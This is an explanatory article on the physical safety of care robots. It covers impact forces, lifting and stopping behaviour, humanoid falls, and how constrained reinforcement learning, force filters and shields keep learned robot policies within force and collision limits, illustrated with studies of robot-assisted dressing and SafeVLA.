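Suppose the robot runs into a 60-kilogram person who is standing freely, and the two move on together. The energy that compresses flesh and padding is

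E = ½ × (M × m) ÷ (M + m) × v²

where M is the robot's mass, m is the person's mass and v is the speed at impact. This gives about 21 joules at full speed and 5 at half speed. The rest stays in the motion of the robot and the person, who are now both moving at about 0.7 metres per second. For a frail person, the fall that follows may do more harm than the blow.

If the robot hits only a loose hand, which weighs perhaps 0.6 kilograms, the formula gives 0.3 joules. If the person is standing against a wall and cannot move away, the body, padding and wall together have to absorb nearly all of the 75 joules, and the motors may add more energy by continuing to push. The speed is the same in all three cases, so a speed limit that is safe in the middle of the room may be unsafe beside a wall.

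A designer can also work backwards from a force limit to a speed. If the body and the padding behave like a spring, the highest force in the collision is

F = v × √(k × (M × m) ÷ (M + m))

where k is the stiffness of the spring. Suppose the chest and padding together give way by one centimetre for every 250 newtons, so k is 25,000 newtons per metre. At 1 metre per second, the robot would hit the freely standing person with a force of about 1,035 newtons, more than seven times the factory limit for the chest. To stay within 140 newtons, it would have to slow to 0.14 metres per second.

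ISO/TS 15066 allows about twice as much force in a brief impact if the body part can recoil, so the robot could travel at 0.27 metres per second. Padding a quarter as stiff would halve the force. But if the designers halved the 140-newton limit to protect a frail person, the robot would have to slow to 0.07 metres per second and would take more than a minute to cross a five-metre room. It makes more sense to move that slowly only near people, which requires a sensor that detects them reliably, including someone on the floor or under a blanket.

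### Too high for one person, too low to lift another

A robot that lifts people cannot use the factory limits unchanged. A 60-kilogram person weighs about 590 newtons. If the robot puts one arm behind the person's back and the other under the thighs, and keeps to the limits of 210 newtons for the back and 220 for the thighs, it can support at most 430 newtons, or about 44 kilograms, so it could not lift most adults. Yet the same limits would let it pull on a hand with 140 newtons, more than four times the illustrative 30-newton limit for the sleeve.

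Much of the difference comes from how the force is spread. A sling that supports 590 newtons over 0.3 square metres puts about 2 kilopascals of pressure on the body. A tight cuff that pulls with 30 newtons on one square centimetre of a thumb puts 300 kilopascals on it, 150 times as much. Direction also matters. A pull along a straight arm puts little torque on the shoulder, but a 30-newton sideways pull on the hand, 60 centimetres away, puts 18 newton metres on it.

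Choosing a weak robot does not fully solve the problem, because a robot arm can push much harder than its payload suggests, especially when it is braced in a good position. Kowalski and colleagues mounted an arm with a rated payload of 7 kilograms beside a bed and had it push on the upper arm of an 80-kilogram dummy. In all eight attempts, it moved the dummy sideways by about 10 centimetres. The fetching robot's weak gripper therefore does not rule out a hard push.

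Setting every limit very low would also leave care workers to do the heavy work themselves. Kowalski and colleagues cite estimates that moving a patient up the bed in the conventional way compresses the base of a nurse's spine with an average force of 6.7 kilonewtons. The recommended maximum is 5.4 kilonewtons for a 20-year-old man and falls to 1.8 for women of 60 and over.

A robot that both dresses and lifts people therefore needs a separate limit for each task. The danger is that it keeps the higher lifting limit while pulling on a sleeve. Designers could tie the higher limit to hardware, such as a coded plug on the sling that unlocks it. The interlock would then only have to detect whether the sling is attached, rather than infer which task the robot is doing.

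### Stopping with a person in the air

Even a well-chosen limit can cause harm if the robot responds to it wrongly. The usual response is to stop, which is sensible when the robot is driving towards somebody but can be dangerous when it is holding a person up.

Suppose a transfer robot has lifted a woman from her bed when a sensor fault triggers a protective stop. The brakes hold, so she does not fall, but she is left hanging in a sling. The straps may press on her thighs or make breathing harder, and she cannot get down by herself. If the fault is in the frame, the robot may also be tipping over.

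Controlled lowering is usually the better response. A manual release can lower the boom without power while a damper limits its speed. At 5 centimetres per second, a person 60 centimetres above the bed would reach it in 12 seconds. But there has to be something suitable underneath. If the woman is halfway between the bed and a wheelchair, lowering would leave her on the floor or on the edge of the seat. If the robot is stable and she can breathe comfortably, it may be better to hold her still for a minute or two while staff come.

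A fixed program could make much of this choice. A load sensor in the boom shows whether the sling is carrying the person's weight, and a position sensor shows whether the boom is over the bed. The robot can stop if the sling is not yet carrying the person, and it can lower the person if the boom is over the bed. If the boom is over the floor, the robot can hold its position and call staff, then lower the person slowly if nobody arrives or if a tilt sensor shows that the robot is starting to tip. None of these steps requires learning, but the designers would have to decide how long the robot should wait. That time should probably depend on the user, since a person with breathing problems may not be able to wait long.

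### A spoon in the mouth

A feeding robot that stops with a spoon between someone's teeth leaves a rigid object in their mouth. A cough or seizure may then jerk their head forward onto it. Limiting the arm's force does not necessarily help, because a locked arm can be dangerous without pushing.

The robot should usually withdraw the spoon straight out along the path it took in. This works if the person coughs or turns away. If they have bitten down, pulling could hurt their teeth, so the arm should yield and let the spoon follow their head until they let go. A simple rule could combine the two responses by having the robot move back slowly and stop pulling if the resistance exceeds a few newtons.

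Both responses need power, so they do not help if the battery fails or an interlock has cut the motors. The designers could make the spoon soft and attach it with a magnet that comes loose under a small sideways load, which protects the person even when the rest of the robot is not working. This design would need testing with people who bite hard or have poor head control, because a loose spoon could become a choking hazard.

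The dressing case has a similar solution. If the force on a caught cuff rises by 10 newtons for every centimetre of pull, moving the arm back 3 centimetres would remove all 30 newtons. A robot that has lost power cannot move its arm back, but its gripper could use a spring that opens the fingers and releases the sleeve. On a transfer robot, a gripper that opened when the power failed could drop the person.

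### Exoskeletons that lose power

When an exoskeleton's motors lose power, its joints can either go slack or lock. If they go slack, a wearer whose legs cannot support them collapses. If they lock, the wearer stays upright but cannot sit down or take a step to regain their balance, and may topple over.

As a compromise, a damper in each knee lets the joint bend slowly under the wearer's weight without electricity, so the wearer sinks instead of dropping. The wearer still needs a chair behind them, an overhead tether or somebody to steady them, because even a slow descent to the floor can hurt a person with fragile bones.

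The 2024 draft of ISO 13482 gives wearable robots their own clause on loss of power. The contents list shows a heading under that clause for inherently safe design but none for added safeguards, which makes sense because many safeguards would lose power along with the motors. The draft also defines a "low-power" wearable robot as one that its user can overpower. Whether an exoskeleton fits that definition depends on the user. A healthy care worker might easily bend a stiff knee joint that a person with paralysed legs could not move.

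### Humanoids that fall when switched off

A wheeled robot usually stays upright when somebody presses its stop button, but a two-legged robot can fall if its power is cut, because it has to keep moving its joints to balance. MIT Technology Review reported that the IEEE Humanoid Study Group, which includes engineers and standards specialists, identified stability as the main safety problem.

In the group's report, *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, Prather and Keller (2025) give an average height of 163 centimetres and an average weight of 66 kilograms for current humanoids. They warn that after a serious failure such a robot could trap a pet, a toddler or an elderly person underneath it. If its centre of mass drops by 80 centimetres, the fall releases about 520 joules, nearly seven times the energy of the fetching robot at top speed. Only part of that would reach a person,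 but a speed limit would not reduce the energy of the fall, since the humanoid may have been standing still.

Leaving the motors on during a stop is safer but does not remove the problem. Prather and Keller point out that a humanoid that is already moving may need to take a step or swing an arm to reach a stable position. That movement could hit the person the stop was meant to protect. Safety standards commonly require that a stop create no new hazard, which a walking humanoid may be unable to guarantee.

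Balance also fits poorly into performance levels because they depend on dangerous failures per hour, and a humanoid may slip on a wet bathroom floor while every sensor and motor is working. The relevant measure is how often it recovers from a slip or a shove, but in 2025 Prather and Keller found no published standard test for this.

The standards leave a gap for home humanoids. ISO is preparing a safety standard for self-balancing robots, but only for industrial sites where public access is restricted or prohibited. In June 2026 it was still a committee draft. For robots elsewhere, the draft refers readers to standards such as ISO 13482. According to Prather and Keller, the current edition of ISO 13482 relies on stability tests for wheelchairs, which do not cover a robot that balances by moving its feet.

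A humanoid could already be made to sit or kneel before its battery runs low, and a switch could prevent anyone from turning off the motors in normal use until the robot is down. A soft cover would reduce the injury if it fell. According to Prather and Keller, only two companies make humanoids without a hard outer surface, and one of them is 1X, the maker of NEO. Keeping people further away than the robot is tall would be more effective, but a robot cannot help someone out of bed from 163 centimetres away. For that task, a wheeled base that stays upright without power seems the better choice, even if it cannot climb stairs.

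### Yielding to a push, and calling staff

In the night-time case, stopping is harmful when the robot is in the doorway. One remedy is to let it roll away when somebody pushes it.

On a level floor, this could work even without power. If the rolling resistance is 2 per cent of the robot's weight, a steady push of about 30 newtons would keep it moving, although starting it would take more. But a robot that rolls freely is dangerous on a slope. At 5 degrees, the upper limit for this robot, gravity would pull it downhill with a force of about 130 newtons, and it could run into the resident. A tilt switch could release the brakes only on level ground. Even there, a resident who leans on the robot for support might fall as it rolls away, so some resistance is useful.

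A robot that still has power can back out of the doorway before it stops, provided its sensors show that nobody is behind it. It does not need to determine whether the resident is confused, or whether they want to go to the toilet or out to the street, because moving out of the way leaves the resident and the staff to decide where the resident goes.

The robot should also call staff in most of these cases, but a call is a weak safeguard by itself. The nurse on duty may be busy, and at home there may be nobody to call. A robot that holds a person or an object in place while it waits therefore needs to detect whether someone has accepted the call, and it needs a second response if nobody has. Designers can set that response in advance for a sling over a bed. This is much harder when the robot has just caught a resident at the top of the stairs, since letting go may cause a fall and holding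 on may become restraint.

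## How are limits trained into a robot's policy, and what do they guarantee?

Training can make a robot less likely to reach the force at which an interlock would stop it, for example by teaching it to ease a sleeve back when the cuff first catches. The simplest method subtracts points each time the robot exceeds a limit, but deciding how many to subtract is hard.

### Why a penalty is hard to set

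Suppose the robot in the dressing case earns one point for each centimetre of sleeve it draws up the arm, up to 60. In one dressing in ten, the cuff catches on the thumb. The robot can pull through, which finishes the sleeve but exceeds the illustrative 30-newton limit. Or it can back off and try again, which takes time and lowers its score by 20 points on average.

If the penalty for breaking the limit is 10 points, pulling through scores higher than backing off, so training produces a robot that wrenches thumbs. With a penalty of 30 points, backing off scores higher. But with a tight jacket, the robot might lose 40 points by backing off, and then a 30-point penalty is too small to make backing off the better choice.

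A huge penalty causes a different problem, which is that the robot scores best by not touching the sleeve. Early in training, the robot's movements are close to random. If one attempt in ten breaks the limit and the penalty is 1,000 points, each attempt loses 100 points on average and earns at most 60. Ray, Achiam and Amodei describe both problems in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They point out that even a designer who knows how safe the robot should be cannot calculate the right penalty before training.

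The rest of the reward can also encourage rough behaviour. In *Learning to Collaborate from Simulation for Robot-Assisted Dressing* (2019), simulated robots had six seconds to put a hospital gown on someone. The trained policies often moved very fast because that earned the most reward, so the researchers tested slowing them down after training.

### A budget instead of a penalty

In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer chooses the outcome and the training program works out how large the penalty must be to reach it. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. The designer sets an acceptable collision rate, and the program adjusts the fine until the car meets that rate.

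The usual mathematical form is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). An ordinary Markov decision process describes the situations a robot can be in, the actions it can take, how likely each result is, and the reward. A CMDP adds a cost and a budget:

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Here π is the policy, J_R is the expected total reward in one run of the task, J_C is the expected total cost, and d is the budget. If a dressing that breaks the force limit has a cost of 1 and any other has a cost of 0, a budget of 0.01 allows the robot to break the limit in one dressing in 100 on average.

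The most common way to solve this problem is to combine the reward and the cost into one score:

J_R(π) − λ × (J_C(π) − d)

The number λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is the penalty for each unit of cost. Training starts with a low λ and repeats a loop. The robot performs a batch of dressings, usually in simulation, and the program works out the average cost. The program then updates the multiplier:

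new λ = max(0, λ + η × (J_C − d))

The constant η sets how fast the penalty changes. Finally, the program adjusts the policy to score better under the new penalty, and the next batch begins.

In the example, the robot at first pulls through every caught cuff, so J_C is 0.10 and the budget is 0.01. If λ starts at zero and η is 50, the penalty rises by 4.5 points a round and reaches 22.5 after five rounds. Backing off then scores better than pulling through, so the policy starts to change. With the tight jacket, the penalty would keep rising until it passed 40, so nobody has to guess the penalty needed in either case.

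However, the policy takes time to respond, so the penalty often overshoots. Breaches then become rare, the penalty falls, and the breaches return. In *ShieldVLA*, Tayal and Nambi (2026) list these swings and sensitivity to settings such as η among the method's weaknesses.

A forerunner of today's methods, constrained policy optimisation, controls the size of each change to the policy instead. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, presented it as the first general-purpose method of its kind to guarantee that a policy nearly meets its constraints after every update. They proved that the expected cost exceeds the budget by at most

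√(2δ) × γ × ε ÷ (1 − γ)²

where δ limits the size of the update, γ is a number below 1 that makes later costs count for less, and ε is the largest average change in cost, in any situation, from following the new policy for one step. With δ at 0.01 and γ at 0.99, the bound is about 1,400 times ε. This is a real guarantee, but it may be far too loose to reassure somebody whose arm is in the sleeve. In simulated navigation tasks, Ray and colleagues later found that the method did worse than those with a Lagrange multiplier.

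### What an average guarantees

Suppose training works, and the finished robot exceeds the force limit in one dressing in 200, half the budgeted rate of one in 100. It will still exceed the limit about five times in 1,000 dressings. For a person who puts on eight garments a day, that is about once every 25 days.

The budget applies only to the expected cost, so a run can exceed it without any flaw in the training. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that such a constraint does not guarantee that every run stays within the budget. Researchers also have to estimate the expected cost from a limited number of runs, so the true figure may be higher than the measured one.

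The average can also be low even when one person bears all the risk. Suppose the robot dresses 100 people equally often. It never breaks the limit with 99 of them, but breaks it half the times it dresses the last person, who has a stiff shoulder. The overall rate is still one in 200. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) identifies the general problem that the constraint pools all starting situations and runs. A separate budget for each group of users would help only if the designers knew which groups to separate.

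If designers measure cost in newtons above the force limit, one pull that exceeds it by 50 newtons counts the same as 50 pulls that each exceed it by 1 newton. The single pull could tear a shoulder, while the person might not notice the smaller ones. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, criticise expected cost for treating rare severe events the same as frequent mild ones.

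### Limits on the worst cases and on every step

One remedy is to apply the budget to the worst outcomes. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) uses conditional value at risk (CVaR) as a safety constraint. CVaR is the average over the worst share of outcomes, such as the worst 1 per cent. Suppose that five of 1,000 dressings exceed the force limit by 20 newtons each and the rest stay within it. The average excess over all the dressings is 0.1 newtons. The worst 1 per cent is ten dressings, the five breaches and five with no excess, so the CVaR is 10 newtons. The robot would therefore meet a budget of 1 newton set on the ordinary average but exceed the same budget set on CVaR.

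*Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* (2023) reports that two earlier methods with CVaR constraints broke their limits less often than methods that constrained the average. However, training with CVaR has to rely on rare events. *BCPPO* (2026) explains that the learning signal can become noisier as CVaR averages a smaller share of the worst cases, in proportion to one divided by that share. For the worst 1 per cent, the factor is 100. CVaR is also an average, although over fewer dressings.

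A stricter rule requires the robot to stay within the limit at every step of every run. This is much closer to what people mean by a ban, but it is hard to train a policy to follow it. *SB-TRPO* (2025) reports that existing methods produce policies that either break such limits or do the task very badly. *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark built from video game scenes, includes a version in which a single violation can end the run in failure. In that version, a standard Lagrange method learned a safe policy in only one scene, where the agent had to climb down into a cave without falling.

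A robot can reach a state where it can no longer avoid breaking a limit. If the arm is moving fast and the cuff has already caught, the force may pass 30 newtons whatever the robot does next. Tayal and Nambi therefore train a second network to estimate whether any sequence of actions could keep the robot within its limits from its current state. If the network estimates that one could, training rewards only progress on the task, so caution no longer reduces the robot's performance in situations that are already safe. Otherwise, training rewards only actions that bring the robot back towards safety.

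This second network can also be wrong, so Tayal and Nambi report measured safety without claiming a guarantee. Their safety scores come from a model that uses images to rate, for example, how close the nearest obstacle is. Such a model would probably miss a thumb bent backwards inside a sleeve.

### Learning a limit by breaking it

Padalkar, Quere and colleagues object in *Guiding Reinforcement Learning with Shared Control Templates* that a robot can learn a constraint from penalties only by violating it. A care robot could not be allowed to learn how hard it may pull on a person's arm this way, because it would injure many people's shoulders first.

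The most common way to avoid hurting people during training is to train the robot in simulation. This works well for collisions with furniture but less well for dressing, because simulators are bad at predicting the force of cloth on a body. Simulated garments tend to stretch more and slide more easily than real ones, so a sleeve that snags on a real elbow may slip past a simulated one. The robot then gets little practice with the snags that the limit is meant to handle. *SafeDojo* (2026) describes training the robot inside a video model instead, which predicts what the camera would see and how likely a collision is. Such a model could predict snags only if its training data contained them.

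Another approach is to learn from people who already do the task safely. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) describes a method that does this without anyone writing down the limits. But a skilled carer rarely bends a person's thumb, so recordings of skilled carers contain few examples of how to recover from a bad snag. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) also identifies the shortage of data on failures and near misses in physical contact as one reason safety lags in general-purpose robots.

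Padalkar and colleagues favour a third approach, removing forbidden actions before the robot starts learning, so that it learns only how to move within the set bounds. They used templates from EDAN, a wheelchair with a robot arm that its user steers with muscle signals. The template for pouring a drink keeps the bottle upright until it is within 30 centimetres of the mug, then makes its tilt depend on the distance. It also prevents the arm from going below the tabletop.

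In a test with two ping-pong balls in place of the liquid, a real arm learned to tip both balls into a mug in 65 attempts, which took 16 minutes. The templates are fixed limits that people wrote in advance, and they work because a bottle's angle is easy to measure and control. A similar template could stop a dressing robot from raising the hand above a set height, but it could not exclude every movement that pulls too hard, because the force depends on the cloth and the person.

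### Dressing experiments on people

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Force-Constrained Visual Policy*, tested a robot that pulls a sleeve up the arm of a person who holds still. They trained a policy in simulation using only camera data. They then used 264 real dressings of 11 people to train a separate network to predict how hard the garment would pull after a proposed movement. During a dressing, the robot rejects any proposed movement with a predicted force above 5.4 newtons and makes the remaining one that the policy rates highest. A filter outside the policy therefore applies the limit, and it works more like a shield with a learned forecast.

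Ten other people, aged 19 to 36, took part in 240 trials with a hospital gown and a cardigan. The robot covered 81 per cent of the arm on average, compared with 71 per cent for two versions without the force model. The average excess over 5.4 newtons was 0.089 newtons, compared with 0.34 and 0.39 for those versions. Lower force coincided with greater coverage, probably because the robot got stuck less often.

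Most of the forces were below the limit, but 0.089 newtons is another average. A pull of 14.3 newtons in one step in every 100, with no other breaches, would give the same figure. That pull would be just below the 15 newtons at which the researchers stopped a trial.

They compared the filter with trained limits only in simulation, where they set the force limit at 40 of the simulator's own units. They used a second simulator with different physics to represent the real world.

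| Method | Share of arm dressed | Average excess force (units) | Dressings needed in the second simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera policy with no force limit | 77% | 45.5 | 0 |
| Camera policy with corrections trained on a force penalty | 77% | 24.6 | 8,190 |
| Policy trained on a force penalty | 58% | 7.5 | 7,987 |
| Policy trained with a Lagrange multiplier | 52% | 4.8 | 8,278 |
| Camera policy with the force filter | 74% | 2.7 | 225 |

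The Lagrange method cut excess force by 89 per cent compared with the camera policy, but it left almost half of the arm undressed. It also needed thousands of dressings to adapt, which would be impractical with real people. A better training method might narrow the gap, but the result suggests a trained limit is not necessarily the best use of scarce data.

In *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions*, Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a force limit into the robot's policy and let people move their arms while being dressed. They recorded 192 trials in which a policy trained in simulation dressed eight people. They then retrained that policy on the recordings, with a reward for progress and a penalty for excessive force, and gave it force readings as an extra input. The retraining required no further trial and error on people.

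Twelve people aged 21 to 39 then took part in 264 trials, of which 168 used the new policy. They made large arm movements, including one they improvised. The new policy dressed 85 per cent of the arm on average, and participants typically agreed that its force was appropriate. In the 48 trials that allowed a direct comparison, it dressed more of the arm than either the camera policy or the earlier force filter. Hao and colleagues suggest that the filter works less well during movement because it cannot predict where the arm will go.

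A fixed rule ended the trial if the force reached 15 newtons in the first study or 18 in the second. This removes much of the objection to learning by violation, because a robot can learn from pulls that are slightly uncomfortable for a healthy volunteer while the fixed stop keeps the force well below what would cause injury. The gap between discomfort and injury may be much smaller for a frail person.

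### SafeVLA

Many newer robots use vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and a written or spoken instruction into movement. In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied the Lagrange method to a VLA. They trained it to find, pick up and fetch objects in a simulator with 150,000 indoor scenes. They penalized it for getting stuck or colliding in corners, hitting obstacles that had gone out of view, damaging fragile items, knocking down precariously placed things such as a knife at the edge of a table, and touching dangerous equipment such as a lit stove.

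They set the budget at 20 per cent of the cost that a model incurred when trained only to succeed at the task. The table gives each method's success rate, then its average cost per run.

| Training | Find | Pick up | Fetch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 82.2%; 12.4 | 91.2%; 7.1 | 60.5%; 43.4 |
| Fixed penalty | 75.0%; 4.8 | 91.8%; 7.5 | 45.0%; 18.2 |
| Lagrange multiplier | 86.5%; 1.9 | 92.8%; 0.4 | 63.7%; 8.1 |

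The fixed penalty cut the cost of finding and fetching by more than half but also lowered success, and it did not reduce the cost of picking up. The Lagrange method cut the total cost by 84 per cent compared with training on task reward alone and slightly improved success, so making a robot safer does not always make it worse at its task. The robot was also safer when it failed. In scenes where almost no run could succeed, its average cost was 2.2, compared with 71.7 for the model trained on task reward alone.

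These are large improvements, but an average cost of 8.1 still means about eight violations per fetch. None of the five hazards involves touching a person, so the results provide little evidence about safety when dressing or lifting someone. The researchers also ran the policy on a real two-armed robot that picked up objects, and published videos of it avoiding obstacles.

The training scenes mattered as much as the constraint. When the researchers trained the robot in simple one-room scenes without the special hazards, its safety cost for finding an object rose from 1.9 to 5.0. Even with a limit on that cost, a robot can't learn to avoid hazards it never meets in training.

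Tayal and Nambi report that their method reduced the safety cost by 57 per cent compared with SafeVLA, averaged over five navigation and manipulation benchmarks, and raised the success rate by 13 percentage points. Trained limits are therefore improving quickly, but the Lagrange multiplier plays no part once training ends. *VLSA* (2025) objects that SafeVLA then has no explicit mechanism to enforce its limits while the robot is working.

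### What training adds to a fixed limit

A learned limit can depend on more than one number. A sleeve dragging over a thick jumper may need a steady pull of 20 newtons, while a caught cuff may add 10 newtons for every centimetre the robot pulls. An interlock set at 30 newtons reacts to neither until the force passes 30. A policy that receives the last few force readings can learn to keep pulling when the force is steady and to back off early when it is climbing.

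Engineers could write a rule about how fast the force rises, but they would need more rules for a bent elbow, a spasm or an arm that drifts downwards as it tires. Training can cover many combinations of these. A robot that backs off early would also make fewer needless stops, so people would be less tempted to bypass the interlock.

In principle, a policy could also learn to respond to signs of pain, such as a wince or a sharp breath. Neither dressing system had such an input, although participants could ask to stop. These signs vary between people. Someone with Parkinson's disease may show little expression, and someone with no feeling in the arm may give no sign at all.

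Training could also help with bans that no simple sensor can enforce. In the night-time case, care workers could watch recordings of a robot near a doorway and mark those in which it kept a resident from leaving. Ray and colleagues point out that methods for learning rewards from human judgements can also learn costs. The resulting policy might recognise some kinds of confinement that the rule "never park in a doorway" leaves out, such as trapping the resident between the bed and the wall. It would still meet its budget only on average. It would also learn the care workers' blind spots, so if they regard a blocked door as fall prevention, the robot will learn to block doors.

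### Unfamiliar bodies, retraining and sensor faults

A learned limit is least reliable in situations unlike those in training. In the study by Sun and colleagues, the force model's average error was about 0.006 newtons for people in its training data and 0.048 newtons for new people. Both errors are tiny, but the second is nearly eight times as large, and even the new people were healthy enough to hold an arm steady. Nobody in either dressing study was over 50. Sun and colleagues expect the model to work for older people if it trains on them, which is plausible but untested.

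Hao and colleagues retrained their policies on a medium-sized body, then tested them on different body sizes in simulation. With the new policy, the sleeve covered 71 per cent of the upper arm on the medium-sized body and 61 per cent on an extra-large one. With a version that learned by copying recorded movements, coverage fell from 54 to 26 per cent. These figures measure success at dressing, not how often the robot would pull too hard. But a policy that can no longer get the sleeve on may also fail to ease off when it should.

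SafeVLA is similarly weak in unfamiliar surroundings. Its budget for finding an object was about 2.3, and its cost in ordinary tests was 1.9. When Zhang and colleagues changed the colours, lighting or materials in the scenes, the cost rose to between 2.5 and 3.2. Every change put the robot over its budget, though it was still much safer than the model trained on task reward alone. In the fetching task, new colours raised the cost from about 8 to 15.

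Retraining can also weaken a limit. A neural network stores its skills in shared numerical settings, so teaching a robot to fold laundry may alter how it pulls a sleeve. If the new training includes no penalty for excessive force, nothing preserves the old limit. The SafeVLA experiments give some indirect evidence. A model that only copied demonstrations succeeded at fetching 14 per cent of the time, with a safety cost of 14.0. The model that had further training on task reward alone succeeded 60.5 per cent of the time, but its safety cost was 43.4. Some of this increase may be because a robot that gets further has more chances to break things, and safety costs fell on the other two tasks. A manufacturer would still need to repeat the safety tests after every update, whereas an interlock on a separate circuit keeps its 30-newton threshold.

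A faulty sensor can defeat both fixed interlocks and learned limits, but a two-channel interlock can detect many such faults. A policy whose force reading is stuck at zero may treat a caught cuff as a loose one and keep pulling. Designers can blank out the sensor's readings at random during training so that the policy learns to be cautious without them, but this prepares the robot only for the faults the designers thought of.

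Even a working sensor may be too slow. Hao and colleagues estimated the robot's force from the torque in its joints and smoothed the noisy readings over time. Each step took about one second. If the newest reading counts for half of the smoothed value, a jump from 5 to 30 newtons appears as 17.5 at the next step and about 24 at the one after. By then the person's thumb has been under the full 30 newtons for a second or more.

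## How does a shield join a learned policy to fixed limits?

A shield checks each action a learned policy selects before the motors carry it out. An interlock can trigger after a sensor measures too much force, but a shield has to predict the force, so it needs a model of what the robot's next movement will do.

### Working out which actions are safe

Engineers build a shield from a rule and a model. The rule specifies what must never happen, such as the robot hitting somebody. The model describes how the robot and its surroundings can change from one moment to the next. A program uses both to compute the safe set, which is all the situations where the robot can still follow the rule whatever happens around it. While the robot is working, the shield permits an action only if that action keeps the robot inside the safe set.

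The program works backwards from the situations that break the rule. It marks those first, then marks every situation from which the robot cannot be sure of avoiding a marked one, and repeats the second step until there is nothing left to mark. For example, the 150-kilogram fetching robot needs 25 centimetres to stop from full speed. If it is driving at full speed towards an occupied chair 20 centimetres away, it has not hit anyone yet, but no command can prevent the collision. The program marks that situation, so the shield has to make the robot brake earlier.

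*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought this method to robots and programs that learn by trial and error. Bloem and others had already proposed shields for ordinary control systems. The paper treats the problem as a game in which the surroundings may make the worst possible move at every turn, and the robot wins if it never breaks the rule. The rules are written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and time. One example is that a valve, once open, must stay open for at least three seconds. A care robot could have a similar rule that it must leave a doorway within five seconds of somebody approaching.

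A shield that prepares for the worst case can rule out too many actions. If a person might stumble into the robot at any moment, there may be no action that is safe in every case, which makes such a shield impossible to compute. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) describes a shield that tolerates a small risk. It permits an action if the robot could afterwards keep the chance of breaking the rule below a threshold over a set number of steps. In the paper's simulation of a delivery drone in wind, a shield that allowed no risk sent the drone the long way round a building. With thresholds of 3 and 5 per cent, the drone could fly between the buildings, and it learned faster.

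However, the threshold applies to each step separately, so small permitted risks can add up to a total risk far above it. If a dressing takes 20 pulls and each carries a 1 per cent risk of a breach, the chance of at least one breach is about 18 per cent.

### Offering safe actions or correcting a bad one

A shield can act before the policy chooses, by giving it a list of safe actions. Suppose a dressing robot can pull, hold, ease back or let go. If another pull would exceed the force limit, the shield takes "pull" off the list and the policy picks from the other three. Alternatively, the shield can act after the policy chooses and replace only unsafe actions, for instance by changing "pull" to "hold".

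Offering a list of permitted actions leaves more of the decision to the policy, which may have learned that easing back frees a caught cuff better than holding still. But some learning algorithms cannot take such a list, and a real arm can move in any direction at a wide range of speeds, so it has far more than four options. Correction is usually simpler for such an arm, because the shield only has to find a safe movement close to the proposed one.

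The shield's corrections can interfere with training, though. If the policy proposes a hard pull and the shield substitutes a gentle one that slides the sleeve on smoothly, the training program may reward the policy for the hard pull. Koenighofer and colleagues recommend linking the reward to the action the shield chose.

### A control barrier function by hand

Many shields for robot arms use a control barrier function, a formula for how far the robot is from breaking a rule. Its value is positive while the robot is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. The shield caps how fast the value can fall, in proportion to the value itself, so the robot slows down as it gets closer to the limit.

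Suppose an arm must stay at least 5 centimetres from a person's face. If d is the distance to the face in metres, the barrier function is d − 0.05. The shield then limits the speed v towards the face, in metres per second, to

v ≤ 2 × (d − 0.05)

The designer chooses the constant, here 2 per second. A larger one lets the arm approach faster and brake later.

| Distance to the face | Distance left beyond the margin | Highest speed towards the face |
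|---|---|---|
| 20 cm | 15 cm | 0.30 m/s |
| 8 cm | 3 cm | 0.06 m/s |
| 5 cm | 0 cm | 0 m/s |
| 4 cm | −1 cm | The arm must back away at 0.02 m/s or more |

If the policy outputs a speed of 0.20 metres per second towards the face when the arm is 20 centimetres from it, the shield leaves the speed unchanged. At 8 centimetres, the shield cuts the same speed to 0.06 metres per second. It limits only the part of the movement that goes towards the face, so the arm can still move sideways. An arm that starts 20 centimetres away and always uses the full permitted speed is 7 centimetres away after one second and 5.3 after two. The arm never quite reaches 5 centimetres under any policy, however badly trained.

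It also assumes that the head stays still. If the person leans forward at 0.20 metres per second when the gap is 8 centimetres, the arm has to retreat at 0.14 metres per second to keep the gap from closing faster than 0.06. A sneeze may move the head faster than the arm can retreat, and the person's face may then hit the arm.

The shield must also run often enough to slow the arm before it hits the face. The dressing robot that Hao and colleagues tested took about one second for each step. If the shield checked the arm only once per step, an arm moving at 0.30 metres per second would travel 30 centimetres between checks and could hit a face 20 centimetres away. With 100 checks a second, it would travel 3 millimetres before the shield reduced its speed.

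### Stopping before a person is in reach

*Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm and Althoff, 2022) describes a shield for a robot arm that shares a table with a person. The policy chooses a new target position about five times a second, and the shield checks the movement 250 times a second. At each check, the shield plans a short piece of the intended movement followed by a complete stop. It then calculates all the space the robot could occupy before stopping and all the space the person could reach in that time. This reachability check assumes that no part of the person's body moves faster than 2 metres per second.

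If the two regions do not overlap, the robot continues. Otherwise, it performs the stop that passed the previous check. The robot begins at rest and never moves without a verified stop available, so it should always be able to stop before the person reaches it.

The shield needs a lot of room. In simulation, a joint moving at full speed takes a little over 0.2 seconds to brake, and a person's hand could travel about 45 centimetres in that time. The shield has to allow for that movement even if the person is sitting quietly.

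When the simulated arm tried to reach random targets, it had a dangerous collision in about 20 per cent of attempts without the shield and in none with it. The success rate was about 65 per cent in both cases. In roughly 10 per cent of the shielded attempts, the person walked into the arm after it had stopped, which Thumm and Althoff counted as a safe collision. In another test, a person stood in the arm's direct path, and only the shielded arm learned to go around them. The results are encouraging, but the person's movements came from one recording of somebody walking up to a table and using a wrench, with small changes to the starting time and position.

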